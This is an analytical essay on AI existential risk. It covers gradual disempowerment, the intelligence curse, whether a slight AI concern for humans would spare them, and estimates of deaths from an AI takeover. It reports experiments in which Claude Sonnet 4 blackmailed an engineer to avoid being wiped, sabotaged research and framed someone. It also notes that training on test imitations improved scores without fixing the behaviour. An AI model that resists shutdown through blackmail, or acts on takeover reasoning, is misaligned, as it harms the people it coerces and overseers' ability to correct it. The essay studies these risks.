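*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (Grace, Young and Hart, AI Impacts, 2024) gives the simplest version of the argument. If AI makes better decisions than people, anyone who wants good results will let it decide whenever the quality of a decision matters. AI could also take over this work by being cheaper or faster. A company whose managers insist on approving every purchase will tend to lose business to one that lets software do the buying. Once AI makes most decisions, people no longer control the future, and the argument concludes that the future will then be bad by human standards.

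Their comparison with a child monarch explains how people could lose control and still keep all their legal powers. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, when he was nine months old. Officials governed in his name, and no law had to remove his powers, because he was too young to tell good advice from bad.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, has a version with an older child. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust, so he must hire a stranger to run it. He can hold interviews, check references and give each candidate a trial, but a clever thief might do as well on all of these as an honest manager. The boy can fire the manager at any time, but he doesn't know when he should.

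The main objection to this argument is that people already use software that is far better than they are at particular tasks, and it has not disempowered them. This is a good objection for most software today. A navigation app chooses the route, but the driver chooses the destination and can tell whether the car has arrived. The objection is weaker for decisions whose results take decades to appear, such as how to invest a pension fund, and for an AI that also advises people on what they should want. AI Impacts adds that people could track which systems prove trustworthy and make them compete for users, much as they do with companies. This should work well for travel bookings but badly for anything people do only once.

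Keeping every decision in human hands isn't obviously better. Henry VI of England, for example, took over the government at 15, was a weak king and lost his throne in a civil war. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson complains that writers on this subject treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He argues that if the AI is aligned, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

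The number of decisions that AI makes is a poor measure of how much control people have lost, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a better measure, which counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. By that standard, Cotra's eight-year-old has lost influence but may regain it when he grows up. People whose advisers improve faster than they do can't count on catching up.

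### When events move too fast

People also need time to choose. AI Impacts compares losing that time to playing Tetris, where the pieces fall faster and faster and the player's moves get worse until the game ends. If a regulator takes two years to write a rule for a product, and each generation of the product lasts five years, the rule can apply for the remaining three. But if a generation lasts only six months, four generations will have passed before the rule is ready.

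AI could help people keep up by summarizing evidence, drafting rules or asking thousands of people for their views. People can also stop some things much faster than they can decide what to do about them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

But somebody has to notice a problem before giving the order. The Philadelphia police, for example, learned only months later that Claude's tip was false. AI monitors could shorten such delays too, but using them would mean delegating more to AI. It is harder to see what could shorten the months or years a society spends arguing about what it wants.

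### Why economies, states and cultures have served people

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how people could lose control of institutions that no longer need them. They argue that large institutions stay roughly in line with what people want because people control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions have never been able to run without people. AI directly threatens this need for people, and they think deliberate control depends on it more than people realize.

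Companies need workers and customers, so they pay wages and make things that people want. If AI did the work, people could lose most of their earnings or, in Restrepo's more hopeful model, keep their earnings while their share of total income shrank towards zero. Either way, a growing share of production would go to buyers other than households. This happens on a small scale when a data center company outbids a suburb's households for electricity, without any hostility towards them.

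States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, who fell within days. Drones wouldn't have changed sides out of sympathy with the crowd. A government that had automated its army, police and offices would still hold elections if the law required them, but it would have much less to fear from ignoring the result.

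The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so those that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out. The Shakers, a religious community that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the United States in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, and increasingly read and answered one another, a way of thinking could flourish even if it was disastrous for the people who adopted it. Davidson, who rejects much of the wider argument, agrees with this point.

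Retired people don't fit the theory well. Most of them do no paid work and no army would call them up, yet rich countries spend roughly 8% of national income on public pensions. Retired people vote in large numbers, and younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Votes and family ties can evidently protect people who are not economically useful. But no country has yet had an electorate made up almost entirely of economically unnecessary people, with no workers who could strike on their behalf.

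Useful people have not always been treated well, as with the men Spain forced to work in the Andean mines. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) makes a related criticism of Kulveit and colleagues' framework, which assumes that institutions today serve people well enough for people to correct mistakes. If that is false in some countries, those countries have less to lose but also fewer ways to defend themselves.

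### How losses could spread

A reduced need for people weakens the economy, the state and culture at once, yet the solution to a problem in one seems to lie in another. If people lose their wages, the state can redistribute income. If the state neglects them, democratic culture can hold it to account. If the culture deteriorates, people can spend their money on something better. Kulveit has complained that discussions of the subject go around in this circle. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but it relies more heavily on a system that the same cause is weakening.

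Institutions could stop depending on people through a series of steps, each making the next one easier. For example, a company might automate the plant that was a town's main employer. The workers' union would then have no dues to spend on elections, so candidates would raise more of their money from the company. The winners would write rules that suit the company, and local people would read in AI-written news, which the company helps fund, that the change was inevitable and probably good.

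*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, the paper says that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections. The research on this is much more mixed. In an experiment during the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one. Over three months, these users saw noticeably different content, but their political attitudes barely changed. This doesn't rule out slower effects, or effects on a whole society that an experiment on individuals would miss.

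Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) starts elsewhere, with governments' habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow structural risks. Sahoo argues that this habit would itself produce an irreversible loss of human control. Urgent problems crowd out thought about consequences. To cope, institutions hand more work to AI, and their staff lose the ability to work without it. Meanwhile, the systems go on applying preferences that people held years earlier. The middle step is the most convincing, since an office that has dismissed everyone who knew how to do a job can't easily take the job back. Sahoo's model helps explain how these mechanisms could fit together, but it can't establish how strong they will be in real governments.

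In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects to the whole approach. Jedlička points out that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario always makes matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies notice what is happening to them and fight about it. They may even react before it happens, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Jedlička therefore expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, possibly before the AI arrives.

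This is a serious gap in the scenario, though conflict isn't the same as rescue. Opposition could slow the process, change its direction or bring to power someone who automates the police. Its timing also matters. A general strike is a powerful threat when companies can't run without their workers and an empty one when they can.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in charge. AI that replaced human labor would remove the first reason and might weaken the second.

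Suppose a government cares only about revenue and taxes income at 30%. In this invented example, schooling a child costs the government $100,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. The government gets back $150,000, so it builds schools. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to $200,000, the government gets back only $60,000 and loses $40,000 on each pupil. Parents might still want human teachers as much as ever but, as Drago and Laine say, nobody in power would gain by paying for them.

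The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with great mineral wealth to have poor people and bad governments. A state that gets most of its money from oil is called a rentier state. It can neglect its people's education and health without losing much revenue, and it doesn't need to bargain with taxpayers. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to staff its offices and army.

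They also suggest checking where governments get their revenue to tell whether this is happening. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue in the OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, whereas oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If other countries came to rely on companies' AI profits as heavily as these two rely on oil, the curse would be taking hold. Governments already publish these numbers, which makes the test useful.

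Institutions' incentives could shift long before AI automated the entire economy. A government that got half its revenue from AI companies would have reason to listen to them more and to its workers less. This weakens one reader's objection to *The Intelligence Curse*, which was that AI able to automate the entire economy would already be dangerously capable, so people would have worse things to worry about than their jobs. Kulveit has conceded something similar about gradual disempowerment, which matters most if no sudden loss of control comes first.

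### What happened in countries with oil

An autocracy rich in natural resources can still improve its people's lives. Drago and Laine themselves discuss Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both desperately poor in the 1970s. Between 1995 and 2014, each had a single autocratic ruler and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

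The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, attribute such differences to threats of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising built welfare states to prevent one. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the country's south, so he had good reason to make himself popular.

Statistical studies don't agree on a general resource curse either. Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016) reviewed 43 studies of natural resources and economic growth. About 40% of the results showed a negative effect on growth, 40% showed no effect and 20% showed a positive effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over very long periods and found no sign that oil made them more autocratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and started to receive most of the profits. Their explanation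 supports Drago and Laine because it attributes the harm to who gets the money. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that countries with strong democracies did not.

Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the resource curse. It had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, and it put the proceeds into a public fund that was worth more than $1.7 trillion by 2025, or over $300,000 per person. This is encouraging for rich democracies that are about to receive large revenues from AI. However, Norway still raises most of its revenue from other sources and still needs Norwegians to run the country, so it has been only partly exposed to the conditions that cause the curse.

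Qatar is a closer match in one respect, because its economy could mostly do without its citizens' labor. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do almost all the work in private companies. Qatari citizens live very comfortably, while many of the migrants who build the roads have low wages and few rights. People there have benefited less from being useful than from belonging to the group that the state regards as its own. This is evidence against the idea that a state looks after people only for what they produce. But the ruler relies on those citizens for support, and AI might make such support unnecessary.

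Some advocates overstate the resource curse. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. The paper's main proposal doesn't rely on this claim. It proposes that governments tax AI use soon, while they still depend on their citizens and have a reason to share the money.

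Drago and Laine doubt that threats of revolt would save people under autocrats with advanced AI. Such rulers could spot nearly every plot and put down uprisings with cheap drones, and if they had built a welfare state out of fear of revolt, they could dismantle it once they no longer felt threatened. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. Research on oil gives this some support, but no oil state has ever been able to do without people entirely.

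### Income that doesn't come from work

Davidson argues, in response to Kulveit and colleagues, that people could lose all their wages and still be rich. If AI systems can't own property, all the income from their work goes to the people who own them. If AIs did earn money of their own, Davidson adds, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. Ownership is very unequal, so Davidson expects economic power to become concentrated among relatively few people, though those people, not AI systems, would still hold it.

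Ordinary people's claim on the income would then depend mainly on politics. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, whether they work or not. In 2016 the governor cut it to about half of what the usual formula would have given, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Legislators have argued over the amount ever since. The payments have continued, which is reassuring, but Alaskans could absorb the cut because most of them also had earnings.

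Kulveit replies to Davidson that people who live on dividends and tax revenue need the state to protect them much more than workers do. Davidson answers that property already depends completely on the state. Both points seem right. The chance of losing one's property might stay the same while the consequences get much worse, because a worker who loses her savings can keep earning and a pensioner often can't.

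David Duvenaud, who wrote the paper with Kulveit, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that setting up protections such as human ownership of AI was a great idea, but he used the English aristocracy to explain why ownership wasn't strong protection. Before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocracy owned most of the land and had all the political connections, yet it missed out on much of the new wealth. People might similarly own the old economy and little of the new one. Davidson answers that AI could invest on people's behalf, but that would help only those with something to invest and access to the best opportunities. In 2025, most Americans had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

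People's share could also shrink without anyone investing badly. Suppose people own 99% of all capital, and the other 1% belongs to automated companies that answer to nobody and reinvest everything they make. Both earn 10% a year on their capital, but people spend half of what they earn.

| Annual return | Growth of people's capital | Growth of automated companies' capital | Years until the two are equal |
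|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 99 |
| 30% | 15% | 30% | 37 |

People get steadily richer in both cases while their share of the economy falls, so they could be comfortable but have less and less say. A 50% tax on the companies' returns would stop this. It isn't clear why anyone would create companies that answer to nobody. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to do so, since an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. The example is most worrying if owners are careless, if the law lets AIs own property, or if AI systems nominally work for people but don't represent their interests.

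### Whether loyal AI would be enough

Davidson's deeper objection is that it is hard to see how *everyone* would lose power in this scenario. If developers had solved alignment, the dozens of people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments would have truthful superintelligent advisers. The advisers would warn these leaders that they were about to lose control, and the leaders would be few enough to make a deal. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If AI is misaligned, he finds the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe much more worrying.

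Kulveit thinks this misunderstands who controls large institutions. A government's AI systems would be loyal to the government, and the people at the top might do little more than sign what the systems produced. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it.

The British monarchy, however, is a doubtful example of power slipping away unnoticed. Parliament's side fought a war against Charles I and beheaded him in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later kings gave up much of their remaining power knowing what had happened to Charles and James. That history resembles a takeover followed by sensible concessions at least as much as a gradual drift.

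Ordinary people might do better if each had an AI that faithfully represented them. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, agrees that this would help but doubts that it would be enough, because companies and states would have AI representatives too. At present, a person who sues a large company faces human lawyers and can sometimes outsmart them. In future, that person's cheap AI might face one running on thousands of times as much compute. The company's AIs could also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal AIs would all have different goals. Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of how such differences affect the bargains that AIs reach. He concludes that people need something like a state that is committed to empowering its citizens, but the state is the institution that Drago and Laine worry about.

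People might also prefer AI that serves them badly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. It didn't count deference alone, since taking good advice is harmless. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though they were more common when people discussed matters such as relationships. Even that rate amounts to many conversations, given how widely people now use AI. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. This is more troubling in the long run than the frequency of severe cases, because it suggests that competition for customers won't reliably produce the truthful advisers on whom Davidson's argument depends.

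Still, a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Davidson argues that people will understand it much better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help them and an enormous incentive to act. A takeover, he says, may be too advanced to stop by the time anyone sees it. This is a good reason to spend more effort on takeover now, but it assumes that people will recognize the gradual problem while they still have the power to address it.

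### Slow adoption and the signs in 2026

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that institutions will hand over control quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity and computers did. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates their three stages with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a useful research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to rely on it is diffusion. They regarded most progress in generative AI as invention, with diffusion still far off. On this view, people will have plenty of time to adapt, and much of their work will be supervising AI.

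That description still fits many hospitals, courts and ministries, but it fits software much less well. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used programming tool that Anthropic owns, from one programming language to another. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is about 100 lines a minute over an eight-hour day. Nobody can read code carefully at that speed, so a supervisor has to rely mainly on automated tests. The engineer's position was somewhat like that of Cotra's eight-year-old, who can judge his manager only by results, although the engineer could have stopped the project at any time and Bun's tests may well be excellent.

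Some institutions have noticed the same problem and pushed back. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) limits each author to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work. The video requirement protects human understanding while letting authors use AI as much as they like, although an author could still memorize a script.

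Voters have also started to pay attention to AI. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties in the November 2026 American elections campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. But it also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, that pro-safety groups did well, and that strong legislation had become much more likely. Jedlička says the gradual scenarios leave out this kind of opposition, which came while most voters still had jobs.

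AI companies' own employees are another source of opposition. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The companies have reason to listen because they still need these employees to build the next model, but automated AI development could end that need.

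## Whether a very small concern for people would be enough

Suppose people no longer have anything to offer an AI and cannot threaten it. Their survival would then depend on how much the AI would have to give up to spare them and whether it had any wish to do so. Nearly everyone who has tried to estimate this amount thinks it is tiny, so the dispute is mainly about whether the AI would wish to spare them.

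### What sparing people would cost

Yudkowsky imagines a system that surrounds the Sun with collectors and asks what it would lose by leaving a gap to let sunlight reach the Earth. The Earth catches πr² / (4πd²) of the Sun's light, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, where r is the Earth's radius (6,400 kilometers) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 million kilometers). Yudkowsky got the price of the cookie by taking the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which is $77.

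Keeping people alive would take much less energy than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes far more energy than the food contains, but would still need only a small share of that sunlight.

Ryan Greenblatt considers a longer timescale in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so a system that could reach them would lose very little by leaving people some of the light from one. Sparing people would mainly delay the system, which would have to expand more slowly at first to avoid making the Earth uninhabitable. Greenblatt guesses that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. Ten billion years is 120 billion months, and many stars will shine for longer than that.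 He concludes that preserving the Earth would probably reduce the resources the AI could eventually use by less than a billionth.

Some ways of keeping people alive would take fewer resources. The AI could ruin the Earth's surface and house people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt thinks might take a trillionth of its resources or even less. An AI that cared only very slightly about people might choose one of these.

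All these figures are guesses about technology that nobody has built. But even if a billionth is too low by a factor of a thousand, the true figure would be only a millionth.

### Why a low price is not enough

Let c be the share of everything the AI could have that it would need to give up to spare people, and let w be the largest share it would be willing to give up to keep them alive. It spares them if w is greater than c. If c is a billionth and w is a millionth, the AI is willing to give up a thousand times what is needed. If w is zero, it will not give up anything to spare them.

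Yudkowsky makes this point by comparison with Arnault, who could easily spare $77 but won't spend it on something that doesn't interest him. Even if Arnault handed out $77 at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more possible gifts than that.

Yudkowsky was answering the argument that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Like Soares's reply to the same hope, the comparison is effective against that argument. But it doesn't show that w is zero, and Yudkowsky doesn't say it does. He has other reasons for expecting AI not to care about people.

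### Christiano's case for slight concern

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, argued in a 2023 online exchange with Nate Soares that w could well be large enough. He meant something narrower than ordinary kindness, which Soares named "pseudokindness". An AI with this minimal concern is willing to spend a tiny fraction of its resources on what weaker beings want, but would not make a large sacrifice for them.

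Christiano's main evidence is that humans care at least a little about weaker creatures. People kill cows when they benefit from it, but not for an arbitrarily small benefit. He thinks people collectively would spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting what weaker creatures want. A millionth of world output is about $110 million a year, and governments and charities spend many times that on conservation and animal welfare, though much of the money goes to species that people find useful or attractive. Humans are the only minds of this kind anyone has observed. Anyone who is confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth of its resources must be confident that it would care a million times less than people do.

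He also argues that very little selects against such a small concern, because a trait that uses a billionth of one's resources will almost never decide who wins a competition. Language models also learn from text by people, who are often kind, and developers reward them for at least appearing kind. An AI could learn to appear kind without being kind. But people developed real concern for strangers and animals through evolution, which wasn't aimed at making them kind either.

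Christiano adds that an AI with many separate drives has many chances to end up with one that includes some concern for weaker beings. Suppose it has 1,000 drives, each with a 1% chance of including such concern. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one drive includes it is over 99.99%. But they may not be independent, because if one training process shapes all the drives, they could all lack concern for the same reason.

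Yudkowsky has argued that human kindness came from a long list of accidents. For example, early humans traded favors, lived among relatives and used empathy to predict what others would do. AI systems don't share this history. Christiano thinks the list supports his view, because if so many different things can each make a mind a little kinder, kindness is probably not so rare. This is a good reply to the claim that AI will almost certainly have no concern for people, but it doesn't show how likely concern is.

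One counterargument Christiano found compelling is that evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, but developers keep training an AI after it becomes clever enough to notice when kindness puts it at a disadvantage. He doubts that this matters unless kindness is a disadvantage in training. It probably is sometimes, because a considerate model gets no reward when a task can be completed only by breaking a rule that protects someone.

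### Soares's replies

Soares accepted that people might do well if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he thinks most ways of satisfying preferences would go badly. For example, an AI might grant people wishes, and all but the most careful people would ruin themselves. An AI that tried to give a baby what the baby wanted would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares also says that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some might commit to one permanently if they had the power.

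Christiano answered that someone who wants to help people, and sees that they hate the help, will normally try something else. An AI can work out that people don't want to die without a complete theory of what they want. If it were unsure how to help, it could leave them alone. That seems right, and it makes Soares's examples more worrying for people's long-run future than for their immediate survival.

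Soares's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an agent won't buy even a very cheap thing if the same money could buy something similar that it likes better. He said he might pay $5 so that all the fish in the world get what they want, but not if he could spend the $5 on fish that also grew up to understand friendship. Similarly, an AI willing to use a small share of its resources on happy people might prefer a trillion simulated people who are always pleased over the 8 billion existing people, who argue and fall ill.

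Many families who love dogs have bought puppies from breeders while shelters were killing healthy strays. Their affection was real, but it didn't extend to the particular dogs that needed it. To survive, people would need an AI that cared about them specifically, not just about something like them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this debate took place, added that concern might not survive a great deal of reflection. People once cared about pleasing the gods of the sky. Many of their descendants don't, because they no longer think of the world in those terms, and they didn't have to become cruel to stop caring. A superintelligence might similarly come to regard "what existing weak beings want" as a confused idea. Christiano doubted that more reflection would make people lose nearly all of their concern for existing creatures.

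The exchange led Soares to take slightly more seriously the possibility that an AI would change people in some direction it preferred instead of killing them. Christiano never predicted a good outcome, and estimated about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

### When slight concern fails

An AI might also keep people alive because someone else wanted it to. Greenblatt suggests that it might meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. It might also make a deal with distant beings it could never contact, if each side could predict what the other would do. Such deals are possible but very speculative, and those beings might have better uses for their resources.

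A slight motive to protect people, whatever its source, would be enough only while protecting them required very little sacrifice. Greenblatt describes several ways such a motive could fail.

One is impatience. A patient AI loses almost nothing by waiting a month. But if an AI values everything 3% less for each year it has to wait, as a human investor might, it loses about one part in 400 from the same delay. That is 2.5 million times a billionth, so even a concern of one part in a million would be far too weak. However, Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely, because a very impatient AI has less to gain from power that takes years to win and is more likely to accept a deal.

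Races between AIs could add just as much to what an AI loses by protecting people. Suppose two AIs are the same size, both double in size every year, and they will eventually divide everything in proportion to their sizes. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up about 6% smaller than its rival. Its share falls from 50% to about 48.6%, a loss of almost 3% of what it would have had. If both could agree to pause, neither would fall behind, and each would again lose only a tiny amount. A lot therefore depends on whether AIs can make agreements they trust.

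Competition might also favor AIs that don't care about people at all. A patient AI that did care could keep its concern without being outcompeted if it competed as hard as the others until its position was secure and was kind only afterwards, but people might not survive until then.

Very small priorities are also easy to neglect. Most people would happily take a slightly longer step to avoid a snail, but they don't look down. Greenblatt says that people and organizations almost never do a good job of fulfilling extremely small priorities that take little effort and are unrelated to their other work. He thinks it is plausible but unlikely that an AI would care slightly about people, know that it did, and never get around to acting on it. The recklessness of the models in Anthropic's security exercises makes this a little more believable.

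### How many people might die

Greenblatt used these considerations to estimate what would happen *if* misaligned AIs took over, leaving out cases in which they gain power by trading for it. He counts changing someone drastically without their consent as killing them, and he counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

He assumes that without any motive to spare people, industrial expansion would kill everyone. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive and a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, so the chance that people are protected is 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. He also gives a 30% chance that the AIs have a strong motive, meaning they would spend more than a thousandth of their resources on it. That would overcome most of the difficulties and raises the total slightly. Some AIs also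 might not want to expand quickly.

He therefore estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Counting deaths in less severe cases too, he expects it to kill about 30% of people on average. With the other causes of death included, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25% and expected deaths at about 50% of people.

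| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including the cases of extinction |
| Seizing and keeping power, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |
| **All causes** | **About 25%** | **About 50% of people die on average** |

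The expected death toll would be about 4 billion people. Industrial expansion accounts for more than half of the risk of extinction, and the deaths it would cause come most directly from indifference.

The deaths in the second row come from conflict. An AI might release a disease because it makes victory more likely, or kill survivors because they still pose some threat. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. An AI could do all this without hostility, like Bostrom's paper-clip maker. If it cared about people only enough to spend a billionth of its resources on them, that concern would do little to stop it, because killing people could decide whether it wins or loses everything. Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs would probably kill more people than stronger ones, because they would find it harder to win without killing.

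Only the third row includes hostility. It also includes cases where an AI wants to remake people to suit some preference it picked up in training. Greenblatt considers such motives unlikely.

The totals depend heavily on the 85%. One reader, commenting on the notes at Redwood Research, put the chance of slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%, and attributed only one percentage point of that to training. If we replace the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation with 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, and keep the 20%, the chance that people are protected from industrial expansion falls from about 70% to 10%.

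The reader expects that if developers were good enough at alignment to make an AI care about people, there wouldn't have been a takeover. A takeover is therefore evidence that developers failed badly at alignment. This is a good reason to put the figure below what one would give for AI in general. It doesn't justify putting it near zero, because an AI could easily care enough to spare people but too little to leave them in charge.

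### The case that almost everyone would die

John-Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in a 2026 forum post, expects about 89% of people to die if there is a takeover, though he thinks the outcome would usually be close to one extreme or the other. In his overall forecast for superintelligence, he gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a few people surviving as if in a zoo. Leaving out the 63% and assuming that the middle cases kill half of humanity on average gives (29 + 4) / 37, or about 89%.

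Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. If machines were about to boil the oceans, people would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He adds that societies have defenses, such as hospitals, armies and power grids, that limit losses until they fail, after which deaths can rise suddenly. He also compares partial extermination to plane crashes. Most accidents kill nobody, many of the rest kill everyone on board, and few kill about half.

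The argument about fighting back is a strong objection to any forecast in which billions of people die by accident while the rest carry on. But it is weaker once a takeover is complete, because the people Greenblatt describes would then have no power left to fight with. Intermediate death tolls are also less strange than the comparison with planes suggests. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of the people in Europe, and most of Europe's institutions survived. Levin also counts zoo-like survival together with extinction, so he and Greenblatt disagree somewhat less about whether the species would survive than their numbers imply.

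Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh costs and benefits as carefully as Greenblatt supposes, since today's systems often misbehave by lapsing into something more like delusion. An AI like that might kill everyone even against its own interests, or it might fail to take over at all.

### What training has instilled so far

Developers can try to train AI to care about people instead of leaving it to chance. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants them to have. But *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the document's ideals.

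The most relevant experiments are in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in fictional dilemmas where an AI working on its own could reach its goal by doing something wrong. In one, an AI reads in a company's emails that an engineer is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. It can blackmail him or accept being wiped. Without extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

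They then trained the model on different sets of examples, measured in tokens (short pieces of text).

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists similar temptations and explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

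The last result is the most encouraging. In those examples, the AI only gave thoughtful advice to someone else and never faced a temptation of its own. The model trained on them still learned to behave well in dilemmas that looked very different from its training, and it needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

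In a broader automated audit of the model's behavior, training on imitations of the test did not reduce misbehavior, even though it had improved the test scores. A developer who trained only on such imitations could therefore think the problem was solved when it wasn't. The advice examples produced the best overall result.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through further training by trial and error. But that further training was also meant to make the model harmless, so this was a fairly easy test of whether good values can survive training for other purposes.

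The good behavior may also depend partly on the role a model is playing. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what "you" believed. If a system's concern for people depends on playing a particular character, that concern could disappear when the system stops playing the character.

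In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods that 28 experienced human researchers developed in up to eight hours each. But Anthropic says the project didn't test whether the gains survive extensive training on other tasks, which a company would do to make a model more capable.

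People who work closely with these models still see a serious problem. In December, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some carefully designed training carries over to some new situations. Lindsey also reported that recent models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it harder to tell whether a model cares about people or has only learned to appear to.

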